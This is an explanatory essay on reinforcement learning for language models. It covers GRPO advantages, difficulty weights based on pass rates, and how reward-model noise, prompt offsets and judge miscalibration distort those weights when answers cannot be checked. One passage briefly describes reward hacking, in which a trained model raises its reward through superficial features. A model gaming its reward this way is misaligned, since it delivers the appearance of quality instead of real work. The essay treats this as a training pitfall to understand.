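# Reward models as a measure of competence in creative writing and summarisation: noise and calibration

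## Background: training a language model when answers cannot be checked

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the model's parameters are updated to make highly rewarded responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be verifiable, meaning that a script compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

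Much of what people ask language models to write has no such check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* that open-ended writing has no unambiguous ground truth. Two stories about a lighthouse can both be good without sharing a sentence. Summaries are a little more constrained, since a claim that appears nowhere in the source text is an error. But one article still allows many acceptable summaries, and the best one depends on the reader.

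When answers cannot be checked, trainers lose both the reward and a running measure of how often the model currently solves each prompt. Some training methods use that measure to decide how much each prompt should count.

### One step on a mathematics problem

Suppose the prompt is a problem whose answer is 42, and the training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The current model writes eight responses, called rollouts, which form the prompt's group. Three end in 42 and get a reward of 1, and the other five get 0.

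GRPO then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, a measure of how the rollout did relative to its group of $G$ rollouts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation of three ones and five zeros is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. So each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$. (Code that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gets +1.21 and −0.72, which changes only the scale, and only slightly.) Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest.

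PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and uses the prediction as its baseline. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that GRPO drops this network and takes the baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. If all the responses get the same reward, as when all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

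The same eight checks also give a pass rate, $\hat{p} = 3/8$, which is the trainer's estimate of the model's competence on the problem. The estimate is coarse, because eight rollouts allow only nine possible values, and noisy, because a model whose true pass rate is 3/8 will get exactly three successes in only about 28% of groups. It is still good enough to guide training. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each prompt's loss by a difficulty weight computed from $\hat{p}$, and this weight is largest for prompts the model solves half the time.

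### The same step on a story

Now suppose the prompt is "write a story about a lighthouse". The model again writes eight rollouts, but there is no answer to compare them with, so the rewards $r_1$ to $r_8$ cannot be assigned. Without rewards, we cannot compute the average, the standard deviation or the advantages, so the update has no direction.

The pass rate is also missing, and it is harder to replace than the advantages. To recover advantages, a trainer only needs scores that rank better stories above worse ones. A pass rate also requires a threshold between success and failure, and nobody has defined success for a lighthouse story. The threshold would have to mean the same thing for a lighthouse story as for a summary of a court ruling.

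### What can stand in for the check

The usual substitute is a reward model, which learns from human preferences. For each training example, a person compares two responses sampled for the same prompt and picks the better one. The example consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$.

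To connect these numbers with the human choices, trainers use the Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over all the recorded pairs:

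$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The best way to lower the total loss is to score the responses people chose above the ones they rejected.

Lambert reports that even when annotators record how much better one response is, the most common practice is to discard that information and keep only which response they preferred. Meta added a margin for the strength of preference in Llama 2, then removed it in Llama 3 after the gains shrank. The comparison also doesn't show whether either response is any good, so two dreadful lighthouse stories make as valid a training example as two excellent ones.

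Jiang and colleagues also object on practical grounds that reward models need a great many annotated pairs and are prone to reward hacking. In reward hacking, the model being trained raises its score through superficial features that happened to accompany human approval.

A generative reward model outputs its assessment as text, often after written reasoning. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on storytelling, argues for this type because existing story scorers output a number or a preference and cannot explain why one story is better. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, kept rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify but dropped single-number reward models for the others. It wrote rubrics (lists of criteria) for these harder-to-verify tasks and trained the language model itself to act as the generative reward model. However, Lambert finds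 that generative reward models still tend to score lower than conventional ones on tests built for reward models.

An LLM judge also gives its verdict in text, but it is a general-purpose language model prompted to do the scoring, with no special training for it. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers impartially, explain the comparison briefly and then give a verdict of A, B or tie. It must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which tend to bias such verdicts.

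### Noise, bias and calibration

Any of these substitutes can fill the empty slots $r_1$ to $r_8$, but the scores they give only partly reflect the quality of the responses. Reward noise is the part of a score that does not reflect quality.

Some of the noise in these scores is random. Suppose an LLM judge gives a story 7 out of 10, then gives the same story 8 on a second reading. Averaging many readings removes most of this noise. Judges are also commonly run at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable, but the repeated score may still be arbitrary. Bradley-Terry reward models already give repeatable scores, so their arbitrariness shows only when the text changes in a way that shouldn't matter. *reWordBench* (2025) collects such changes, which preserve the meaning of a text or the correct ranking of two responses. They alter both reward models' scores and their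 ranking accuracy.

Bias is error in the same direction every time, so averaging repeated scores does not remove it. A judge that adds a point for every extra page will do so on every reading. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three biases that earlier work had found in LLM judges: the position of an answer, its length, and whether it came from the judge's own model family. Telling bias from randomness requires repeated scores from several judges on the same texts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) collected such scores for student essays, with every judge scoring every essay more than once, in 110,571 calls. The repeats show how much a judge's scores for the same essay vary, and comparing judges shows which ones are consistently harsh.

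Whether an error in scoring is noise or bias can depend on whether the scoring prompt varies. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that slight changes to the prompt, such as the order of the rubric's items, shift the score of an unchanged response. These shifts look like random noise across many possible prompts, but become a bias if a trainer uses the same prompt for a whole run.

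Random mistakes by a judge can also bias the measured pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If that judge replaced the script in the mathematics example, where the true pass rate is 0.375, the expected share of passes would be $0.375 \times 0.9 + 0.625 \times 0.3 = 0.525$. More rollouts would not correct this overestimate. If the error rates are known, one can work backwards to the true pass rate, but estimating them requires a sample of responses whose correctness is already known. For stories, the nearest thing to such a sample is a set of human opinions.

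Calibration concerns the probabilities implied by a reward model's scores. Suppose a reward model scores one story 2.2 points above another. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a 90% chance that a person will prefer the first story. If people prefer the higher-scored story in only 70 of 100 such cases, the reward model is overconfident, and so poorly calibrated. It may still rank stories as well as any scorer could. Dividing all its scores by about 2.6 would lower the 90% to 70% without changing any ranking.

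A judge can be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated on particular groups of cases. For example, a judge that assigns 70% confidence to its verdicts could be right 80% of the time on other models' answers and 60% of the time on answers from its own model family, and it would look perfectly calibrated over an even mix of the two. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* treats each bias as miscalibration on an identifiable group of cases.

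### Ranking responses and comparing prompts

Liu and colleagues leave open whether a trainer can use a reward-model score to judge how competent the current model is on a prompt. They tested their weighting on science questions and tool use, all with checkable answers. They list creative writing and summarisation among the limitations, since the method would need a proxy there, such as reward-model scores, "introducing additional noise and calibration challenges".

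Those challenges are more serious for some uses of the score than for others. Suppose a reward model gives the eight lighthouse stories 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2, −0.5 and −1.0. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.96, so GRPO can again compute advantages, which range from +1.73 for the highest-scoring story to −1.52 for the lowest-scoring. To compute a pass rate, the trainer also has to choose a passing score. Five of the eight stories pass if it is 0, but only two pass if it is 1.

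Adding 2 to all eight scores leaves the advantages unchanged, because the formula subtracts the average. But with the pass threshold at 0, the pass rate rises from 5/8 to 8/8, so the model appears to have mastered lighthouse stories even though the stories are the same.

A shift like this, common to all responses to one prompt, is called a prompt offset, and Bradley-Terry training does not determine it. The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so anything added to both cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states formally that reward functions that differ by a prompt-dependent constant imply the same preference probabilities. Two reward models could therefore make the same predictions for every collected comparison but differ on which prompts the language model answers well.

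A score can be used to rank the responses to one prompt, as GRPO does, or to compare prompts with one another, as a difficulty weight does. Ranking requires the scores to order the responses roughly as people would. Comparing prompts also requires that a score of 1.4 mean about the same on a lighthouse story as on a summary of a court ruling. Human comparisons train the reward model for ranking, but the loss doesn't enforce a common scale across prompts. A trainer who compares prompts therefore relies on whatever consistency the network carries over from one prompt to another, which might be quite a lot, since a single network scores every prompt.

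One could try to put the scores of different prompts on a common scale by having annotators compare responses across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this is possible because nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt. If the typical quality of responses varies from prompt to prompt, the responses in such pairs will also differ more in quality on average, so people should label them more reliably.

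A quality scale that is comparable across prompts may still not measure competence. Annotators would have to say whether a story about a lighthouse is better than a summary of a court ruling, which is an odd question. Prompts also differ in how good a response they allow, so a perfect two-line summary may impress people less than a middling story. On a mathematics problem, a model can reach a pass rate of 1, which means it has nothing left to learn there. A quality score doesn't show how close a response is to the best possible for its prompt, even when scores are comparable across prompts.

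## Theory: why training favours prompts the model solves about half the time

Under GRPO, prompts that the model always or never solves have no effect on training, and prompts it solves about half the time have the most effect. GRPO has no explicit difficulty weight, so this is a side effect of how it computes advantages.

### The weight hidden in GRPO

Take a group of $G$ rollouts with 0/1 rewards, and let $p$ be the share of correct ones. The average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Each correct rollout and each wrong one therefore get the advantages

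$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The group has $Gp$ correct rollouts, and their advantages add up to $G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The $G(1-p)$ wrong ones add up to the same amount with a minus sign. Ignoring signs, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} |A_i| = 2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, prove this formula and use the total as a measure of how strongly one prompt pulls on the model in an update. With eight rollouts, it can take these values:

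| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total pull | Pull as share of maximum | $p(1-p)$ as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 | 87% | 75% |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 7.75 | 97% | 94% |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 7.75 | 97% | 94% |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 | 87% | 75% |
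| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 | 66% | 44% |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A single correct answer among eight gets a large advantage, but because there is only one, the prompt as a whole contributes less to the training update than an evenly split prompt. The contribution falls slowly at first as the split becomes less even, so a prompt with two correct answers out of eight still makes 87% of the maximum contribution.

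The total only approximates the size of the update, since the contributions of different rollouts can partly cancel. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for one group, leaving out GRPO's clipping and its penalty for drifting from a reference model. The update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between two average gradients, one that makes the correct rollouts more likely and one that makes the wrong rollouts more likely. That difference also varies between prompts, so the pass rate determines only the $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ factor.

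### Why the exponent is one half

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so a correct rollout gets an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one gets $-p$. The total absolute advantage is then $2Gp(1-p)$, which gives the steeper weight in the last column of the table. GRPO divides by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its total is $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

The division gives very easy and very hard prompts a larger share of the training. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often one model solved each in 64 attempts. If groups were very large, prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would get 13.9% of the total pull without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the difference was much smaller, with 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

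The best-known theoretical argument for favouring middling prompts uses $p(1-p)$. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, consider the model $\pi^*$ that training would reach if it maximised the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. They measure the distance between the two models by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and state that

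$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{init}} \,\|\, \pi^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The right-hand side is largest at $p = 0.5$, which suggests that training can change the model most on prompts it solves half the time.

However, the formula is an approximation for large $\beta$, not a strict bound. At $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the exact divergence is 0.035, below the formula's minimum of 0.045. A weaker penalty also moves the peak. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact divergence is largest at a pass rate of about 0.1, which would favour hard prompts. Weak penalties are realistic, since Dai and colleagues note that trainers now commonly drop the penalty altogether. The divergence also measures the whole distance to the optimum, which may not match the gain from one update.

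The experiments in the same paper are better evidence. Bae and colleagues kept only prompts with pass rates in a band around one half, and replaced the others until the batch was full. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The filtered runs overtook plain GRPO in fewer than half as many updates.

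### DAPO's filter and the limits of small groups

Groups with identical rewards still use computing time and take up places in the batch, even though they produce no update. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one wrong answer, and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

The probability that all $G$ rollouts get the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, this is under 1% for a prompt the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that the average is 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64.

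The filter therefore discards many prompts that the model can sometimes solve. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this, arguing that a fixed group size biases training towards a narrow band of prompts of medium difficulty. It instead adapts the number of samples to each prompt, so that the model is more likely to solve a hard prompt at least once.

Small groups also make any weight computed from the pass rate unreliable. For a prompt with a true pass rate of 5%, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.22. Eight rollouts usually give an estimate of 0, and otherwise at least 0.33. The average estimate is 54% of the true value. According to Bay and Yearick, the average estimate reaches 95% of the true value with 11 rollouts when the pass rate is one half, and with 69 when it is 5%.

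### SC-SDPO: an explicit weight for self-distillation

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it cannot single out the line where a derivation went wrong. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), gives each token its own signal, but loses GRPO's hidden weight. Liu and colleagues put the weight back and call the result SC-SDPO, for "scale-consistent". One training step works as follows:

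1. The model writes eight rollouts for each of 32 questions, and a script marks each one right or wrong.
2. The same model then acts as its own teacher. Its prompt now contains the question and some feedback, typically a rollout that got the right answer. It does not write a new answer. It reads the original rollout and computes, at each position, how likely every possible next token is in light of the feedback.
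3. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with it. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A token that the teacher considers twice as likely gets +0.69, and one it considers half as likely gets −0.69.
4. The trainer multiplies each question's loss by $w = [\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})]^{1/2}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the pass rate from step 1.
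5. To keep the overall size of the updates stable, the trainer first divides each weight by the average of the non-zero weights in the batch.

Suppose a batch has four questions, and the model answers them correctly 1, 3, 4 and 8 times out of eight. The raw weights are 0.33, 0.48, 0.50 and 0. Dividing each by 0.44, the average of the three non-zero weights, gives final weights of 0.75, 1.10, 1.14 and 0.

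SDPO needs an explicit weight because its signal does not fade as questions get easier. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question from the open model Qwen3-8B before any training. The gap between the model's predictions with and without feedback was about the same at every pass rate above zero. Without the weight, a question the model always solves would therefore contribute as much to the update as one it solves half the time.

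To justify the exponent of one half, the SC-SDPO paper repeats the analysis of Bae and colleagues with rewards standardised as in GRPO. The leading term becomes $1/(2\beta^2)$, which is the same for every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The paper then bases the square root on the size of GRPO's updates. This makes SC-SDPO consistent with GRPO, but it doesn't prove that GRPO's weighting is best. The constant term could also be an argument for weighting all prompts with pass rates between 0 and 1 equally.

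### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on each of five tasks. Four were undergraduate-level questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science, and the fifth required the model to make the right call to a software tool. They scored each version by its average accuracy over 16 answers per test question.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy (%) |
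|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 |
| GRPO | 65.8 |
| SDPO without weights | 71.6 |
| SDPO, only questions with pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 | 70.7 |
| SDPO, weight $p(1-p)$, frozen before training | 68.2 |
| SDPO, weight $p(1-p)$, updated at every step | 71.3 |
| SC-SDPO, weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, updated at every step | 74.8 |

Only the square-root weight beat plain SDPO. The steeper weight and the filter both did slightly worse, so favouring questions the model solves about half the time is not enough to improve results. The frozen run also used the steeper weight, so the fair comparison is with that weight's unfrozen score of 71.3. The frozen run scored about 3 points lower, but part of that gap may come from its different normalisation, which let the total weight vary from batch to batch.

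On a second model, OLMo-3-7B, SC-SDPO raised the average from 68.3 to 70.1. Scores rose on all five tasks for both models. But the largest gains on Qwen3-8B were in physics (5.8 points) and biology (5.0), where the test sets had only 80 and 50 questions. The results also have no error bars, so the difference between 71.3 and 71.6 means little.

The frozen weights come from *PACED* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026), which reports much better results with them. The paper's argument is about the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients across problems. On problems the model can't solve, the gradients point in nearly random directions. On problems it has mastered, the remaining corrections are specific to each problem and largely cancel. The measured ratio follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at intermediate pass rates.

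Xu and colleagues estimate each pass rate once, from eight rollouts, and keep the weight $p(1-p)$ fixed for the whole run. In self-distillation of a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, this beat unweighted training by up to 8.2 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. They argue that outdated pass rates do little harm because the weight is robust to moderate errors. The two papers may differ because of how much the model changed during training. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the rate in the SC-SDPO tests, so their pass rates probably went out of date much more slowly.

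Pass rates can shift a great deal during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) followed 1,495 school mathematics problems through a GRPO run. Of the problems that started at medium difficulty, only 21% were still at medium difficulty at the end. Yet a fixed easy-to-hard ordering, based on pass rates before training, reached 65.2% on the test set, against 64.4% for standard GRPO.

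### Which prompts should count most?

Dai and colleagues derive the same formula for GRPO's hidden weight but regard the weighting as a defect. They argue that the best training material is a hard problem the model sometimes solves, because it exposes a weakness and supplies at least one correct answer to learn from. Their method replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's formula with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. This gives every prompt with mixed results the same total weight, $G$. They then multiply this weight by a factor proportional to $e^{-p/2}$, which gives harder prompts more weight.

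Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.6 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with standard GRPO, 38.7 with equal pull, and 39.8 with the tilt towards hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) applies a similar idea to DAPO by amplifying the advantages of correct answers to hard prompts.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, found that the best prompt difficulty to emphasise changes during training. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two runs, one favouring easy prompts and the other hard ones. The easy-focused run improved faster at first, and the hard-focused run did better later. At the end, the hard focus was best on AIME 2025, while the easy focus was slightly ahead on two easier benchmarks when the model had a single attempt.

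Their method, A-GRAE, therefore changes the emphasis as the batch's average reward $\omega$ rises:

$$A_i' = \frac{\omega}{2}\cdot\frac{A_i}{\sqrt{p}} + \frac{1-\omega}{2}\cdot\frac{A_i}{\sqrt{1-p}}$$

The first term favours hard prompts and the second favours easy ones. Adding A-GRAE to GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 76.5% to 78.3% on the MATH benchmark and from 10.3% to 11.3% on AIME 2025. Those gains also reflect a separate change to the advantages of correct answers, so they can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

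The two papers may disagree less than it seems, because their methods favour hard prompts by different amounts. In the method of Dai and colleagues, a prompt with one correct answer out of eight has about 1.5 times as much influence on training as one with seven. In the hard-focused run of Yu and colleagues, it has 2.6 times as much. When Dai and colleagues raised their ratio to 2.1, the average score fell from 39.8 to 39.0.

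Li and colleagues also found that a moderate shift towards harder problems worked best. They trained a small model on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems with three random seeds. Training only on problems with three to five correct answers out of eight gave 64.5% accuracy, about the same as standard GRPO. Moving in stages from easier problems to those with two to four correct answers gave 65.9%. Going further, to problems with one to three correct answers, gave 64.1%.

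*MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to prompts the model mostly solves. The researchers observed that few prompts have pass rates near one half, and that accuracy on prompts with all 16 rollouts correct falls to about 95% after the next step. They hold the weight at its maximum for all pass rates between 0.5 and 1, and add a penalty to preserve accuracy on prompts the model has already mastered. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. The new weight alone changed single-attempt accuracy by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, and slightly lowered it on one of them.

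*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats each pass rate as a separate task and learns a weight for it during training, instead of choosing a best difficulty in advance. This keeps any single level of difficulty from dominating the loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average mathematics score was 50.8 with this method and 49.4 with GRPO.

On this evidence, mildly favouring prompts that the model solves somewhat less than half the time seems safest, at least late in training. But the differences are mostly one or two points, and nearly all the comparisons use mathematics problems and small models. The case for giving no weight to prompts with a true pass rate of 0 is much stronger than the case for giving the most weight to any particular pass rate.

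### What the weights take for granted

All these weights assume rewards of 0 or 1, for which the average determines the spread. Continuous scores with the same average can have different spreads, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best exponent might differ for such scores.

The weights also assume that the check is accurate, so that $\hat{p}$ differs from the model's true competence only because of sampling noise. If a reward model does the checking, its errors also affect the weights.

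Finally, a pass rate has to mean the same thing for every prompt, because the weights divide a limited amount of training among prompts. Even checkable tasks don't fully satisfy this. The science questions in the SC-SDPO tests are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing gives a pass rate of about one quarter, and a question with that pass rate gets 87% of the maximum raw weight. The same pass rate on the tool-use task would show much more skill, since the model has to produce the exact call, but it would get the same weight.

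SC-SDPO also needs feedback that improves its teacher's predictions. *DemoPSD* (2026) gives a verified line of reasoning and the true answer as examples of such feedback. When no rollout for a question in the science tasks is correct, the trainer has nothing to show the teacher, so giving that question a weight of zero loses little. For a lighthouse story, no rollout can ever be verified as correct. The trainer could show the teacher the highest-scoring story instead, but the reward model would then determine both how much the prompt counts and what the model learns from it.

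## Theory: what happens to the weights when a reward model supplies the pass rate

To weight a prompt by difficulty, such as a request for a story about a lighthouse, a trainer has to turn reward-model scores into a pass rate. The simplest way is to choose one pass mark for all prompts and use the share of rollouts that score above it as $p$ in the weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This can go wrong if the reward model scores all responses to a prompt too high or too low, if individual responses land on the wrong side of the pass mark, or if noise gives equally good responses different scores. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

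### Prompt offsets

A reward model's prompt offset, written $b(x)$ for prompt $x$, cancels from the Bradley-Terry loss, so training does not determine it.

Statisticians who fit the Bradley-Terry model to a fixed set of items, such as chess players, face a milder version of this problem. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), only one constant remains undetermined if the comparisons link all the items to one another. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes that constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero. In ordinary preference data, no comparison links a story about a lighthouse to a summary of a court ruling, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Making every prompt's scores average zero would fix these constants, but it assumes that responses are equally good on average for every prompt, and the pass rate is supposed to measure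 whether they are.

However, a reward model computes every score from the same weights, so what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. Vivid detail varies between responses to the same prompt, so comparisons set its weight, which then applies to every prompt. But a feature of the prompt alone, such as a request for a poem, has the same value for both responses and cancels out of the difference between their scores, so its weight gets no training signal and stays at its initial value. Real networks mix the two kinds of feature, so training can also raise or lower a prompt's scores overall as a side effect.

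*ResponseRank* similarly concludes that real reward models' scores are comparable only between responses linked by similar comparisons in the training data. If the data compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, there is no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

Suppose the current model writes a good response half the time on each of two prompts. Without any offset, the scores on both prompts would follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the good responses would be the ones above 0. Now suppose the reward model adds 1.5 to every score for one prompt and subtracts 1.5 from every score for the other. With a pass mark of 0, the apparent pass rates are 93% and 7%, so both prompts get a weight of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.50, which is the maximum.

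The symmetric weight is at least the same for both prompts. Dai and colleagues' method, which favours hard prompts, would give the prompt at 7% about 1.5 times the weight of the one at 93%, even though the model is equally competent on both. An offset can also raise a weight. A prompt with a true pass rate of 93% and an offset of −1.5 would appear to have a pass rate of 50%, so the trainer would give the maximum weight to a prompt the model has nearly mastered.

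Offsets cancel out of GRPO's advantages unless the trainer first converts the scores to passes and fails. After that conversion, all eight rollouts for the prompt with the +1.5 offset would pass in 58% of groups, and those groups would produce no update. Without the offset, the eight would all pass or all fail in under 1% of groups.

A reward model can also stretch or compress its scores on some prompts. Unlike the offset, this changes the predicted preference probabilities and therefore the loss, but a poorly calibrated reward model may still do it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this factor too. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a multiplier shared by all the responses to a prompt scales the centred rewards and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels.

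| Quantity computed from one prompt's scores | If a constant is added to all of them | If a positive constant multiplies all of them |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | No change | No change |
| Advantages without division by the standard deviation | No change | Change in proportion |
| Standard deviation | No change | Changes in proportion |
| Pass rate with a common pass mark | Changes | Changes, unless the pass mark is 0 |

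If each prompt's pass mark is the average score of its group of responses, the offset cancels, but about half the responses pass on every prompt, however good or bad they are. All prompts then get roughly the same weight, and the pass rate no longer measures how competent the model is on each one. The pass mark therefore has to come from outside the group and carry the same offset as the group's scores.

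Offsets matter less when a trainer follows a single prompt over time. If the reward model stays fixed, $b(x)$ is the same at step 0 and step 200, so it cancels from the change in the average score. A rising score can therefore indicate progress on a prompt even if the score's level does not show whether the model has mastered it.

### Wrong verdicts

Even with no offset, some good responses will fall below the pass mark and some bad ones above it. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the share of good responses that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) the share of bad responses that pass. If the model's true pass rate is $p$, the apparent pass rate is

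$$F(p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for 0/1 rewards and lets both error rates vary from prompt to prompt, so a prompt offset is a special case. In the example with the offset of +1.5, all the good responses and 87% of the bad ones pass, and the formula gives $0.87 + 0.13 \times 0.5 \approx 0.93$.

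Suppose the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.3. The apparent pass rate then runs from 0.3, when the model never writes a good response, to 0.8, when it always does. The table compares the resulting weights with those from perfect verdicts, and also includes a lenient and a strict reward model.

| True pass rate | Perfect verdicts | TPR 0.8, FPR 0.3 | Lenient: TPR 0.95, FPR 0.6 | Strict: TPR 0.4, FPR 0.05 |
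|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, the weight is almost the same for every prompt. Prompts that the model always or never does well on should get no weight, but they get at least 80% of the maximum. The other two columns seem to me to have a different problem, not a worse one. A lenient reward model gives the most weight to prompts where every response is bad, and a strict one gives the most to prompts where every response is good.

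 The peak at one half has disappeared in both cases.

GRPO's protection against uninformative groups also fails. If all eight responses in a group are bad, the false positive rate is 0.3 and the errors are independent, the eight verdicts agree only 6% of the time ($0.7^8 + 0.3^8$). The other 94% of groups contain both passes and fails, so a filter like DAPO's would keep them, and the model would learn from differences due entirely to the reward model's errors.

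Recovering the true pass rate from the apparent one requires dividing by TPR − FPR, which also enlarges the sampling error. In the example above, an apparent pass rate of 0.55 measured from eight rollouts has a standard error of 0.18, which the correction raises to 0.35. A true pass rate of one half is then hard to tell from almost any other.

Wrong verdicts also change how fast the model learns. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker by $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. In their simplified model of GRPO, with learning rate $\eta$, the true pass rate changes as

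$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{F(p)\,(1-F(p))}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

The pass rate climbs towards 1 if good responses pass more often than bad ones ($J > 0$), however noisy the verdicts, and falls towards 0 if bad responses pass more often ($J < 0$). With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, the formula gives about half the normal speed at a pass rate of 50%, a third at 90% and an eighth at 99%.

El Mansouri and colleagues also find that training improves on the starting model whenever $J$ is positive, but they prove that it ends at a strictly lower pass rate than it would with perfect verdicts. Their result differs because their analysis includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the equation above leaves out. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the two balance closer to the starting model.

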